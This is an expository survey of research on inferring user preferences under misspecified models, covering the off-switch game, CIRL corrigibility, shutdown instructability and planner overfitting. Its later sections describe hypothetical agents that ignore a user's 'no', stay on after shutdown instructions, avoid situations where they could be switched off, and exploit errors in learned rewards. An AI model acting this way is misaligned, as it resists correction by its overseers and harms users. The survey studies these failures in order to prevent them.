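An agent that adopts some assumptions will get them partly wrong. What it infers from unlimited data in that case is the subject of Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Some errors in the Boltzmann model turn out to be harmless. If the true β is 2 and the agent assumes 1, it thinks every difference in value is twice as large as it is, but it still ranks all courses of action correctly. (With little data, a wrong β can do some damage, since an agent that assumes too high a value becomes overconfident after each choice.)

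The Boltzmann model also tolerates many patterns of mistakes. The agent identifies the best behaviour as long as, in every situation, people take every action at least occasionally and the best action most often. The approval example violates this condition because the better reply gets less approval. By contrast, Skalse and Abate prove that a model that assumes people never make mistakes tolerates no error at all.

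None of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor for the user. Suppose the user's discount factor is δ_u and the agent assumes δ_a. Take any function Φ that gives a number to each situation, and add

δ_a · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from situation s to situation s′. For someone who discounts by δ_a, these additions cancel along any path, apart from a constant at the start. They have no effect on that person's behaviour, so the agent can't infer from behaviour whether they are part of the reward. For a user who discounts by δ_u, each step leaves a remainder of (δ_a − δ_u) · Φ(s′). Since Φ can be as large as one likes, the remainder can outweigh everything the user actually cares about, however close the two discount factors are.

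Skalse and Abate (2024) study the size of this error in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They use a distance between reward functions that is 0 if both rank all courses of action in the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite ways. With any error in either the discount factor or the agent's assumptions about what the user's actions lead to, they can't guarantee a distance below 0.5, which they consider very large.

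These are worst cases. In simpler ones, the damage depends on the delay before the payoff. A user with a discount factor of 0.9 might be indifferent between a payoff of 1 now and a larger one later. If the delay is two steps, the later payoff is worth 1.23 when it arrives. An agent that assumes a discount factor of 0.95 infers 1.11, which is close. If the delay is 50 steps, the true value is 194 and the agent infers 13.

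Another of their theorems looks even worse, because it shows that the Boltzmann model can't guarantee any distance below 1 if the agent's picture of the user's behaviour is even slightly off. One reason is that near ties are easy to reverse. At β = 1, a user who prefers one of two options by 0.01 picks it 50.25% of the time. If the agent's figure is half a percentage point too low, it infers the opposite preference. The distance ignores the size of the stakes, so this counts as a complete reversal even though the user would hardly notice the difference. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that weaker guarantees might be possible with a less strict measure, or by excluding some reward functions in advance, provided that the true one stays in the set.

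Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more optimistic conclusion, although they also start with a worst case. For any set of observed actions from a continuous range, they construct a person who differs from the agent's model by an arbitrarily small KL divergence, yet leads the agent to a squared error more than half the largest possible. This person's behaviour differs from the model only at the exact actions in the data, which they consider unlikely in practice.

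They then prove that the error stays within a limit if both the person's behaviour and the agent's model are strongly log-concave in the reward parameters θ. Roughly, this means that if raising the reward of chocolate makes someone choose vanilla less often, raising it further never makes them choose vanilla more often. The limit is

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence of the model from the person

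where c measures how strongly the condition holds. At c = 1, a divergence of 0.01 allows an expected squared error of at most 0.02. Any improvement in the human model therefore lowers the limit. In simulated grid worlds and a lunar landing game, including tests with data from real people, small errors in the human model did not produce large errors in the reward.

The two groups disagree partly about what to measure. Hong and colleagues compare the numbers in θ and assume that only one θ fits the data best. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption usually fails and that two reward functions with similar numbers can recommend opposite behaviour. They also object that nobody has shown how often log-concavity holds.

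An assistant's model error also has to be small compared with the differences the assistant is trying to detect. In the approval example, the model predicts 70% approval for accurate replies and 50% for agreeing ones, and its KL divergence from the user is only about 0.085 per rating. This is enough to reverse the ranking because the two kinds of reply differ by only 20 percentage points.

Experiments suggest that whether a learner knows a person's bias matters more than which bias it is. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with various biases in random decision problems and a driving task. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality hurt the learner's inferences far more than the choice of bias did when the learner knew which bias the person had. In one grid world, a simulated person who looks at most four steps ahead walks to the bottom reward because the top one is too far away to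 notice. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the top reward can't be much better. The person would take the same route every time, so watching them longer would only strengthen this conclusion.

If the learner knows the type of bias, irrational behaviour can be more informative than perfect behaviour. For example, if a person makes more mistakes when less is at stake, the learner can infer from how often they err how much better the best option is, whereas perfect choices would reveal only which option is best.

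### Options the user did not consider

The Boltzmann formula depends on the set of options, C, and the agent may also be wrong about C. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice a larger, cheaper pack. A robot that thinks the shopper compared both packs infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging and paying more.

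Under the formula, if the shopper saw only the flashy pack, the probability of buying it was 1 whatever their preferences, so the robot should learn nothing from the purchase. Suppose the robot instead assumes that the shopper chose between two packs and preferred one or the other with equal strength, with β times the difference in value equal to 2. Each purchase then multiplies the odds that the shopper prefers the flashy pack by e² ≈ 7.4, and after three purchases the odds are about 400 to 1. Similarly, an assistant may conclude that a user doesn't want sources because the user never asks for them, when the user doesn't know that it can provide them.

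The paper tested such errors with simulated people who demonstrated routes across four grid worlds. The median loss from a wrong choice set was 0 for every type of error, since the robot's belief often didn't shift enough to change its behaviour, but the average loss varied a great deal. If the best option is in both the person's real choice set and the one the robot assumes, the loss from assuming too many options in a given case equals the gain from assuming too few, and vice versa, so the average over both errors is exactly zero.

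The worst errors occurred when the robot wrongly thought the person had the best option and also didn't know about some options the person did have. The loss could then be ten times the largest loss when only one of these conditions held.

A realistic bias can have a similar effect. In a fifth grid world, the simulated person considered only routes that end at the goal, so they walked through lava. The robot assumed that they had also considered a route that avoids the lava but never reaches the goal, and it therefore inferred badly wrong preferences.

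Some of these errors are easy to detect. If the person picks an option outside the robot's assumed choice set, the robot can detect that the set is wrong and fall back on a safe default. The harmful errors are those in which every choice the person makes falls within that set.

### Users who are still learning

A new user of a streaming service may try several genres before learning that they like thrillers best. Standard methods treat these early choices as evidence of stable preferences. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, ask what an observer can infer from a user who is still finding out what they like.

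They first assume only that the user's average regret per choice falls towards zero. The observer can then find the best option by assuming that the user's latest choice is the best one. If the user's total regret after T choices is at most √T, the observer's is at most √T + 1. After 10,000 choices, that limit is 101, or about 1% of the highest possible reward per choice if rewards lie between 0 and 1. More data does help in this case, because the user's mistakes become rarer.

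But the observer can't learn how much better the best option is. Suppose a viewer watches ten films from each of three genres and then only thrillers. After 30 films, an agent that uses the Boltzmann model with β = 1 infers that the viewer likes all three genres equally. After 330 films, the ratio of thrillers to comedies is 31 to 1, and the inferred difference in value is ln 31 ≈ 3.4. After 3,030 films, the inferred difference is 5.7, and it keeps growing although the viewer's tastes haven't changed. The viewer would make the same choices whether they found comedies slightly worse or unbearable. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover these differences from such a user.

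The result is better for a user who keeps making Boltzmann mistakes while their estimates of the options approach the true values. The observer can then infer how much the options differ in value from how often the user chooses each one, and the average error goes to zero. This requires the user to keep choosing worse options at a rate that depends on their value. In both cases the observer only watches, whereas a real recommender also decides which films the user discovers.

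### Feedback credited to the wrong action

An agent may understand what feedback means and still attribute it to the wrong reply. For example, a user might find out only the next day that some advice was bad, and then give a low rating to whatever the assistant sends that day. In *Misspecified Beliefs about Time Lags*, Li and Pei (2020) study an agent that is wrong about how many steps pass between an action and its effect. The agent's hypotheses include the true effect of each action, and every action is informative.

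If the agent settles on one action, attributing feedback to the wrong recent action does no harm, because its recent actions are all the same. The agent can settle only on the best action. If it keeps switching, the share of time it spends on the best action can be arbitrarily close to zero, whatever the discount factor.

Li and Pei give an example with two actions, A and B, in which feedback arrives one step late and a myopic agent thinks it is immediate. With their free parameter set to 0.01, A succeeds 2% of the time and B 1%. The agent nearly always sees a signal x when A fails and a signal y when B fails. It gives this true hypothesis a small probability and considers two others. One is that A is better and y is twice as common as x whatever the agent does. The other is that B is better and x is twice as common as y.

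While the agent takes A, it mostly sees x, which favours the hypothesis that B is better, so it switches to B. It then mostly sees y and switches back. The first signal after each switch still comes from the previous action. For example, just after switching to B, the agent sees x, which B produces only 1% of the time under the true hypothesis. In a typical cycle, the agent takes each action three times in a row, and the odds of the true hypothesis against either rival fall by a factor of about 110 every six steps. The agent spends about half its time on the worse action and grows more confident that the true hypothesis is false.

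Frequent switching causes the damage. If the agent took each action at least seven times in a row, the correctly credited signals would outweigh the one misattributed signal in each run, and the true hypothesis would gain on average. An assistant comparing two reply styles would therefore be less vulnerable to this error if it tested them in long blocks instead of alternating between them.

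## When the agent asks, and when it stops listening

The agents in the earlier sections learned from what followed their actions, but an assistant can also ask the user before it acts. Asking is a form of exploration because it takes some of the user's time now and may improve what the agent does next. Deference means asking the user, or following a correction that conflicts with the agent's own estimate. An agent that judges questions by their value of information will defer only while it expects to learn something useful from the user.

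### What a question is worth

Researchers often study deference in the assistance games mentioned in the last section, where the agent has to infer the shared reward from what the person says and does. (Older papers call this framework cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL.)

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) uses a very small assistance game to study when an agent would let a person switch it off. The agent has a plan worth U to the person, and switching the agent off is worth 0. The agent doesn't know U but has a belief about it. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the agent off.

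A person who knows U and never errs allows the plan only if U is positive, so waiting has an expected value of E[max(U, 0)]. An agent that doesn't ask goes ahead if E[U] is positive and switches itself off otherwise, which is worth max(E[U], 0). The gain from asking is therefore

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The gain from asking, like the value of information in bandit problems, is never negative. It is positive whenever the agent thinks the plan could either help or harm. If the plan's expected utility E[U] is positive, the gain is the average harm that the person's veto would prevent.

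Suppose the agent's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then

E[max(U, 0)] = μ · Φ(μ/σ) + σ · φ(μ/σ)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and φ its density. The table uses a mean of 1 and assumes that a question costs 0.05. The last column also assumes that one answer settles all later tasks of the same kind.

| Standard deviation of the belief | Probability that the plan does harm | Gain from asking, per task | Effective horizon above which the agent asks |
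|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 0.40 | Asks at any horizon |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 | Asks at any horizon |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.0042 | 12 |
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.0000018 | 28,000 |

With a standard deviation of 0.5, the agent doesn't ask if the answer applies to only one task, because the gain of 0.0042 is less than the 0.05 needed to justify asking. If the answer also applies to later tasks, the gain adds up to 0.0042/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor, and the agent asks once its effective horizon, 1/(1 − δ), exceeds about 12 tasks. Halving the standard deviation again raises the required horizon to about 28,000 tasks, so a modest increase in confidence can stop the agent from asking even if it gives much more weight to later tasks.

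Patience helps only if the agent can reuse the answer. If every task needs its own question, the agent incurs the penalty for asking each time it gains from an answer, so the horizon makes no difference. If the user's wishes change often enough that an answer lasts ten tasks on average, the answer is worth at most 0.042, and even an extremely patient agent won't ask when the penalty is 0.05.

The agent computes all of this from its own belief. Suppose that belief has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the effective horizon is 10, but the plan's true value is −3. One question would prevent a loss of 3 on every task, and the loss prevented on the first task alone is sixty times the penalty for asking. The agent still values the answer at only 0.0042 per task, so it doesn't ask. In the off-switch game, the person's response is the only source of information about U, so nothing else would correct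 the agent.

### Users who give wrong answers

An agent has a reason to wait only if it thinks the person's decision depends on U. If the off switch worked at random, like a lightning strike, waiting would merely risk losing a plan that the agent expects to be good. For a normal belief, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues separate the two effects:

gain from asking = σ² · E[slope] − |μ| · P(correction)

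The slope is the rate at which the probability of permission rises with U. A correction is any decision that overrides the agent's best guess. If the person never errs and the agent's belief about U has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, the terms are 0.704 and 0.309, and their difference is again 0.40. For lightning, the slope is zero, so only the loss remains.

In their main example the person follows the Boltzmann model from the last section and errs mostly when little is at stake. A constant error rate is easier to work with. If the agent thinks the user gives the wrong answer with probability ε whatever the stakes, a free question is worthwhile only if

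ε < (gain with an error-free user) / E|U|

With a standard deviation of 2, the agent asks as long as it expects fewer than 22% of the answers to be wrong. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it stops asking at an error rate of 0.4%. Stopping this early is sensible if the agent is right to be confident. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. But an agent that is wrongly confident will also withhold the switch from a competent adult.

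Some agents can also ignore the answer. Suppose the user says no, and the agent thinks 5% of the user's answers are wrong. The agent with a standard deviation of 2 lowers its estimate of the plan's value from 1 to about −0.93 and complies. The agent with a standard deviation of 0.5 lowers its estimate only to 0.66, concludes that the user probably made a mistake, and goes ahead. A second no would bring this estimate slightly below zero if the agent treated it as an independent judgement, but would not change the estimate if the agent assumed the user was repeating the same mistake.

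### Fully updated deference

As an agent gathers evidence, it becomes more certain of what the user wants, and the gain from asking shrinks towards zero. Once it thinks it has learned all it can, correction has no value to it. This objection to relying on the agent's uncertainty is called fully updated deference.

The essay *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* notes that an agent certain of U is indifferent between asking and not asking in the original game, because it already knows what a rational person would answer and loses nothing by asking. If asking had even a tiny downside, the agent would prefer not to ask. The same is true if there is any chance that the person will err, since Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is optimal for an agent certain of U only if the person is perfectly rational.

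The agent's belief can narrow just as fast when the agent is learning the wrong thing. Suppose its belief about the plan's value, U, starts with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, and it assumes that each rating equals U plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 5. The belief's standard deviation falls to 0.5 after 94 ratings and to 0.25 after 394, whatever the ratings are. If the plan is worth −1 but the user rates it 2 points too high because it looks thorough, the ratings average 1. After 94 ratings, the agent values an answer from the user at 0.0042 per task, although an accurate answer would avoid a loss of 1 per task. Asking would help here only if the user judged a proposal more accurately than finished work.

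A critic replying to the essay argues that the trouble comes from misspecification, not from uncertainty or human irrationality as such. If the agent knows exactly how people err and its prior covers what they might want, it stops asking only when it has good reason to. It fails when its prior or its model of people is wrong. The essayist agrees that this is a severe problem and suggests that researchers could either build more accurate models of people or have agents remain uncertain about which model is right. The essayist prefers the second approach because any model of people is likely to contain errors.

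Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn against simply making an agent less certain. In their simulations, the agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Excess uncertainty made it defer more but also made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

The critic's reply is right about the cause, but it does little to protect an agent that doesn't know its model is wrong. Uncertainty over several models of people also makes answers harder to interpret, as it did with ratings in the last section. The critic also worries that an assistance game lets users correct the agent's beliefs about its objective but not how it forms them.

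### An error in the agent's own program

A programming mistake can make the rule itself wrong. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) constructs a game in which the agent chooses between a safe action with a reward of 1 and a risky one with a reward of 2 − 52θ. The number θ describes the person's preferences and is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action's reward is either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programmer has accidentally reversed a sign, and the agent uses 2 + 52θ instead.

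The person can issue orders, which the agent treats as evidence about θ. But an agent with the sign error expects either 2 or 54 from the risky action, so it chooses that action whatever it infers from the orders. The sign error and θ = 1 occur together 5% of the time and result in a loss of 50, which lowers the expected reward by 2.5. No case gives a reward above 2, so the expected reward is negative whatever the person orders. A shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the faulty agent has no incentive to obey it.

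If the program instead forces the agent to obey shutdown instructions, the person can order the safe action and then, if the agent disobeys, shut it down. This yields 1 from a correct agent and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But the faulty agent will avoid situations where the person could shut it down, if it finds a way.

Carey considers two ways to remove this incentive. The first gives the agent a large reward for shutting down, but this achieves nothing because even a correctly programmed agent would then shut down. The second gives the agent the reward it would have expected from continuing. This works if avoiding the shutdown button would leave the agent slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding it would leave the agent slightly better off, for example because it can use the button's parts for something else.

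Carey's worked examples all use the sign error, but he notes that a wrong prior would produce the same problems with trivial changes to the examples, and that a wrong discount rate could produce related ones. For example, an agent whose prior gives zero probability to the plan being harmful expects to gain nothing by asking, and can only interpret a "no" as a mistake. The guarantee in the off-switch game doesn't apply to this agent because it assumes that the agent's beliefs are correct for the evidence it has.

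Carey argues that the guarantee would hold in practice only if designers made the agent uncertain about everything that might matter. He considers this intractable and recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even if the rest of the program contains large errors. The agent should also have no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define a standard for such an agent in terms of what it does, so that it doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs. They call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

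- It always shuts down when the person requests it.
- It ensures that the person requests shutdown whenever continuing would be worse in expectation.
- Shutting it down never leaves the person with a negative expected payoff overall.

They prove that such an agent has a non-negative expected payoff for the person. If continuing is worse than stopping, the person requests shutdown and the agent stops. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping, and the third condition makes stopping acceptable. The standard requires constant supervision, and a person can supervise well only with accurate information about what the agent will do next. They also found that none of the earlier methods they reviewed made an agent accept correction in all plausible toy examples.

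### Orders the agent cannot explain

Carey's agent misunderstands what its actions are worth. An agent's model may also leave out something the person cares about, and *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) simulates this case. In each round, a person orders one of ten actions, and a robot obeys or takes a different one. Each action has ten features, and the person's preferences are weights on those features. The person usually orders a good action but sometimes errs. The robot estimates the weights from all the orders so far and takes the action that looks best. It gets an order every round whatever it does, and its actions don't affect later rounds, so it never has to explore.

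A robot whose preference model has the right features eventually does better than one that always obeys, because it learns to recognise the person's mistakes. Its long-run advantage is larger when the person makes more mistakes, although it then learns more slowly from their orders. It also becomes less obedient, eventually following an order only if the order is optimal.

The results depended strongly on the kind of error in the robot's features:

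| Robot's features | Obedience | Reward compared with always obeying |
|---|---|---|
| Some missing | Lower than it should be | Sometimes lower |
| Some irrelevant ones added | Higher than with the right features | Higher, and eventually as high as with the right features |

For example, suppose three actions score (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) on the two features the robot knows about. The middle action can't be the single best one under any weights, because if it beats one of the others, it loses to the third. If the person orders it because of a feature the robot doesn't know about, the robot can only treat the order as a mistake. If the robot also has a feature on which the middle action scores highest, it can explain the order and may follow it. An irrelevant feature does less damage than a missing one because the robot can learn to give it a weight near zero.

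Milli and colleagues use this to detect missing features. Their robot estimates weights by maximum likelihood, picking those that make the orders so far most probable. They prove that such a robot follows its first order whenever some set of weights makes that order the best one, provided the weights can't grow too large. The robot therefore obeys its first ten orders and calculates, for each one, whether it would have followed that order if it had seen no others. If the share it would have followed isn't close to 1, the robot probably lacks a feature, so it keeps obeying. This robot earned more than one without the test when features were missing, and did equally well when it had the right features.

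This is a model check, because it can reject every set of weights at once. It also relies on the robot estimating the weights by maximum likelihood. An ideal Bayesian robot's prior may lead it to disobey even an order that some weights could explain, so its first responses are a less clear test. Another advantage of maximum likelihood here is that a wrong assumption about how often the person errs doesn't change the robot's actions.

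Carey points out that the check can miss other errors. Suppose the person always orders the better of two actions, but the robot treats them as the same action and always performs the worse one. Its predictions of the orders then look perfect, so it passes the check and keeps performing the worse action forever. If the better action is shutting down, the robot will never shut down.

### Why a long game gives the agent a reason to stay on

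The off-switch game has one round, so an agent that shuts down gives up only the plan it proposed. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* extends the game to 100 rounds without discounting and gives the agent two possible actions. If the agent proposes one and the person tells it to shut down, it infers that the proposed action is harmful. But the other action might be useful for the remaining 99 rounds, so the agent stays on, does nothing for the rest of the round, and proposes the other action in the next one.

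The essay fixes this by letting the person also answer "wait". A rational person would say "wait" if another action were worth proposing, so an instruction to shut down now implies that no action is worthwhile and that the agent would gain nothing by staying on.

The repair can easily fail if the person can confuse "wait" with "shut down". Suppose the agent initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the other action is worth 1 per round and a 50% chance that it is worth nothing. It also thinks that a person who should say "wait" says "shut down" by mistake 1% of the time. After an instruction to shut down, the agent still thinks there is about a 1% chance that the other action is useful. If asking again reduces reward by 0.05, staying on to ask is worthwhile at any effective horizon above about 5. An agent with a long enough horizon would stay on even if it thought such mistakes were much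 rarer.

The person could make fewer mistakes by judging one small action at a time instead of a long plan, but the number of questions grows with the length of the task. With a penalty of 0.05 per question, asking before each of forty steps adds up to a penalty of 2. If the value of each step has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the answers are worth only 0.17 in total, so the agent acts without asking. The essay compares this with a household robot that asks whether to switch off before it picks up each mug, which would be safe but nearly useless. The critic doubts that small steps are always easy to judge, since a person who approves individual bits sent over the internet may have no idea what they do.

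These failures are fairly mild, because in most of the essay's examples the agent that ignores a shutdown instruction pauses or asks again and doesn't carry out the plan the person rejected. The essay suggests treating this as partial compliance and studying how far it protects people.

### Noisy choices and options that users cannot compare

In the off-switch game, the agent starts with a belief about U whose source is unspecified. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) formalises the agent's uncertainty by letting chance pick U before play begins. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that in that version the agent doesn't learn the person's preferences and the irrational person perversely tries to minimise their own utility.

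In their version, the person first sends the agent a set of choices between pairs of options. The person chooses with some random error, and the agent uses the choices to estimate the value of every option and its own uncertainty about each estimate. It then acts, does nothing or defers. Their results agree with the earlier game:

| | Person never errs | Person sometimes errs |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is uncertain | Deferring is optimal | Deferring is optimal if the agent is uncertain enough relative to the person's errors |
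| Agent is certain | Deferring is as good as the best alternative | Deferring is never optimal |

If messages have a cost, an agent that is certain never defers, even to a person who never errs.

Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which the agent learned from 30 noisy choices. An agent that kept only its single best estimate never deferred. Three agents that represented their uncertainty in different ways deferred in some cases, and how well they approximated that uncertainty made relatively little difference. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers shouldn't use models that give only point estimates.

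That advice helps with an agent that ignores its uncertainty, but not with one whose uncertainty is too small because its hypotheses are wrong. The paper's proofs assume both players know the correct prior, which the paper acknowledges is unlikely in practice. It also leaves repeated games to future work.

In a later paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) consider people with several aims that they can't reduce to one scale. Suppose one reply scores 9 for accuracy and 3 for ease of reading, and another scores 5 and 8. A user who gives both aims equal weight prefers the second reply, by 6.5 to 6. If the weight on accuracy varies between occasions with a standard deviation of 0.1, the user picks the first reply about 29% of the time.

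An agent that assumes a single scale treats these reversals as errors. If it is also certain of its estimates, it never defers, even though the user has made no mistake. Developers often create this problem by collecting preference data in which people must choose one of two answers. Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people say they can't compare the options, and having the agent learn a separate value for each aim. If the person never errs, deferring is then at least as good as any alternative. The researchers also expect the agent to defer more often, since it has more to estimate.

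It also matters whether the agent proposes the option with the greatest expected improvement or the one the user is most likely to accept. Benavoli and colleagues call the second strategy "corporate" because it leads to many exchanges, which suits a company that charges by use.

For shutdown instructions, they use lexical priority instead of relying on the value of information. The agent first compares plans by whether they comply and considers the task only to break ties, so no number of future tasks can justify ignoring the instruction. A fixed bonus for complying wouldn't guarantee this, because a long enough horizon can outweigh it. If complying gives a reward of 10 and staying on gives 1 per task, an agent with an effective horizon above 10 tasks will stay on. An infinite bonus would make all compliant plans equally good, so the agent couldn't choose between them.

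They recommend building this priority into the agent, because it would be hard to learn from preference data. If the data don't record whether the person wanted a shutdown on each occasion, the agent may learn that people always prefer shutdown or never do. Lexical priority is much harder to apply to vaguer rules. Taken literally, "do not kill" would forbid the agent from driving, since every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident.

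## What long planning horizons do to a mistaken agent and to its users

An agent that has stopped asking its user questions plans from whatever model of the user's preferences it has already formed. If that model is wrong, planning further ahead can make the mistake worse, because errors accumulate over the steps of a plan. A far-sighted agent may also find that it can get more reward by changing the feedback or the user than by serving the user better.

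The agent plans with discount factor γ, while its results are still evaluated with discount factor δ. A designer may set γ below δ, so that the agent plans less far ahead than its users care about.

### How a small reward error adds up

Suppose the agent's estimate of the reward for each action is off by at most ε. Its estimate of any plan's total reward, discounted by γ per step, is then off by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ). In the worst case, the agent underrates the best plan and overrates the plan it picks, each by this amount, so the plan it picks can be worse than the best one by up to 2ε/(1 − γ).

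For example, suppose ε is 0.05, and one reply style earns 0.60 per reply while another earns 0.51. The agent may estimate 0.55 for the first and 0.56 for the second, choose the second, and lose 0.09 per reply. The total discounted loss is 0.9 at γ = 0.9 and 9 at γ = 0.99. The agent makes the same wrong choice at both horizons, and the total is larger at the longer one only because later replies are discounted less.

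Errors about the consequences of actions can grow with the square of the planning horizon. Suppose each step earns a reward of at most 1, and the agent misjudges by one percentage point the chance that a reply drives the user away. With an effective horizon of H steps, keeping the user is worth up to H, so the agent can misjudge the value of each reply by up to 0.01 × H. Over H steps, the total error can reach 0.01 × H², which is 1 at a horizon of 10. At a horizon of 100 it is 100, which is the most total reward the agent could earn.

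### The best planning horizon for an uncertain agent

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, ask how far ahead an agent should plan if it estimates its model of the world from limited data. The agent sees n outcomes of every action in every situation, treats the resulting estimates as exact, and plans with γ. Write H = 1/(1 − γ) for its planning horizon and H_δ = 1/(1 − δ) for the horizon over which results count. The loss compared with the best possible behaviour is then, with high probability, at most

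R_max · (H_δ − H) + 2 · R_max · H² · k

where R_max is the highest reward at any step and

k = √( ln(2 · S · A · N / q) / (2n) )

S is the number of situations, A the number of actions, and q the accepted chance that the bound fails. N is the number of policies (complete rules for acting) that are optimal at this γ under at least one model of the world.

The first term is the loss from ignoring the distant future, and it vanishes when γ equals δ. The second is the loss from planning with an imprecise model, and it grows with the square of the horizon. N also grows with the horizon. At γ = 0 the agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward whatever its model predicts, so barring ties, only one policy can be optimal. At long horizons almost any policy can be optimal, and the agent may overfit by picking one that suits chance patterns in its data.

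This bound assumes that the agent knows the rewards exactly, so its squared term concerns only errors about the world. A second theorem in the same work lets the agent estimate the rewards from noisy samples, but that noise averages out as data accumulate, whereas a misread rating does not. For a lasting reward error of up to ε, two lemmas from the proof imply that 2εH replaces the squared term. The table compares the two guarantees with R_max = 1 and δ = 0.99:

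| Planning horizon H | Largest loss with errors only about the world (k = 0.005) | Largest loss with errors only about rewards (ε = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91 | 92 |
| 50 | 75 | 60 |
| 100 | 100 | 20 |

An intermediate horizon gives the best guarantee when the agent is wrong about the world, but when it is wrong about rewards, the guarantee keeps improving up to the full horizon, as it always does when ε is less than half of R_max. A shorter horizon therefore compensates for a poor model of the world but, by this measure, not for a poor model of what the user wants.

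The guarantees are very loose. No agent here can lose more than 100, so a limit of 100 guarantees nothing. Even with ten situations and two actions, k doesn't fall to 0.005 until each action has been observed roughly 200,000 times in each situation.

Experiments show the effect with far less data. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with ten situations and two actions, set δ to 0.99, and gave the agent between 5 and 50 short runs of experience. The loss was typically lowest at an intermediate γ. The best γ averaged between 0.4 and 0.65, so an agent whose results counted over about 100 steps did best by planning two or three steps ahead. In nearly every problem, the best γ rose with the amount of data. The team found the same pattern in a program that knew the rules of its task exactly but could only sample possible futures. It benefited from searching deeper as it sampled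 more futures.

*Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) replicated the result and got similar benefits from a planner that assumed it would sometimes act at random. *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Rathnam, Murphy and Doshi-Velez, 2021) offers one explanation for why a shorter horizon works. Planning with γ = 0.9 when δ is 0.99 amounts to expecting a 9% chance at every step that the task ends with nothing more to earn. The paper proves that this leads to the same behaviour as expecting a 9% chance of landing in a random situation, so a short horizon works like a prior that makes the agent trust its model less.

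When the data are uneven, a shorter planning horizon adds doubt in the wrong places. Rathnam and colleagues calculate that the prior it implies is strongest for the actions the agent has tried most, even though the agent knows those best. An agent that chooses its own replies collects this kind of uneven data. The paper's experiments on this point were inconclusive, though, and in a task with a small reward nearby and a large one far away, a shorter horizon stopped helping as more of the data came from good behaviour.

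Other work adjusts the horizon as the agent learns. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) sets a horizon for each situation based on how much model error the agent would accumulate near it. In *POMRL*, Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022) study an agent that faces a series of related tasks and carries what it learned about the world from one to the next. Their bound on the average loss tightens as the number of tasks grows, and they derive rules for slowly raising the discount factor γ.

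An assistant that set its planning horizon by the amount of data it had would plan further ahead as it served more users. But this rule would also lengthen the horizon of an assistant that misreads its feedback, and more data doesn't correct the misreading.

### How planners find the largest reward errors

A single limit ε for all situations doesn't show where an agent's estimate of the reward is less accurate. The estimate may be nearly right in familiar situations and badly wrong in unfamiliar ones. This is dangerous because a longer plan can reach more of the unfamiliar ones.

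Suppose ordinary service earns 0.5 per step. The agent could instead spend ten steps earning nothing to reach a situation where it expects a reward of 1 per step but the user would get nothing. It will do this if γ¹⁰ is above 0.5, which requires γ above about 0.933. An agent with γ = 0.9 therefore stays with ordinary service, while one with γ = 0.99 leaves and never earns anything again. A shorter horizon protects the user in this case because the error in the distant situation is 1, more than half of R_max.

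Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, measured how planners exploit errors in rewards learned from human preferences. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) They trained a scorer on pairwise comparisons of short clips of simulated robots. At each step, a planner generated 256 variations, each 20 steps long, on the behaviour of an imitation policy. It then blended them, giving more weight to higher-scoring plans. A "hard" search gives nearly all the weight to the highest-scoring plans.

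| Task and source of comparisons | True return, gentle search | True return, hard search |
|---|---|---|
| Running robot, crowd workers | 480 | 262 |
| Opening a drawer, 500 simulated comparisons | 707 | 504 |
| Opening a drawer, 300 human comparisons | 851 | 216 |
| Sliding a plate, 500 simulated comparisons | 950 | 436 |

With the human comparisons, hard search never opened the drawer in 20 runs, while the imitation policy on its own opened it every time. Hard search did well on all four of these tasks when the planner had the true reward. Searching harder can also improve results with a learned scorer, as it did on a window-opening task.

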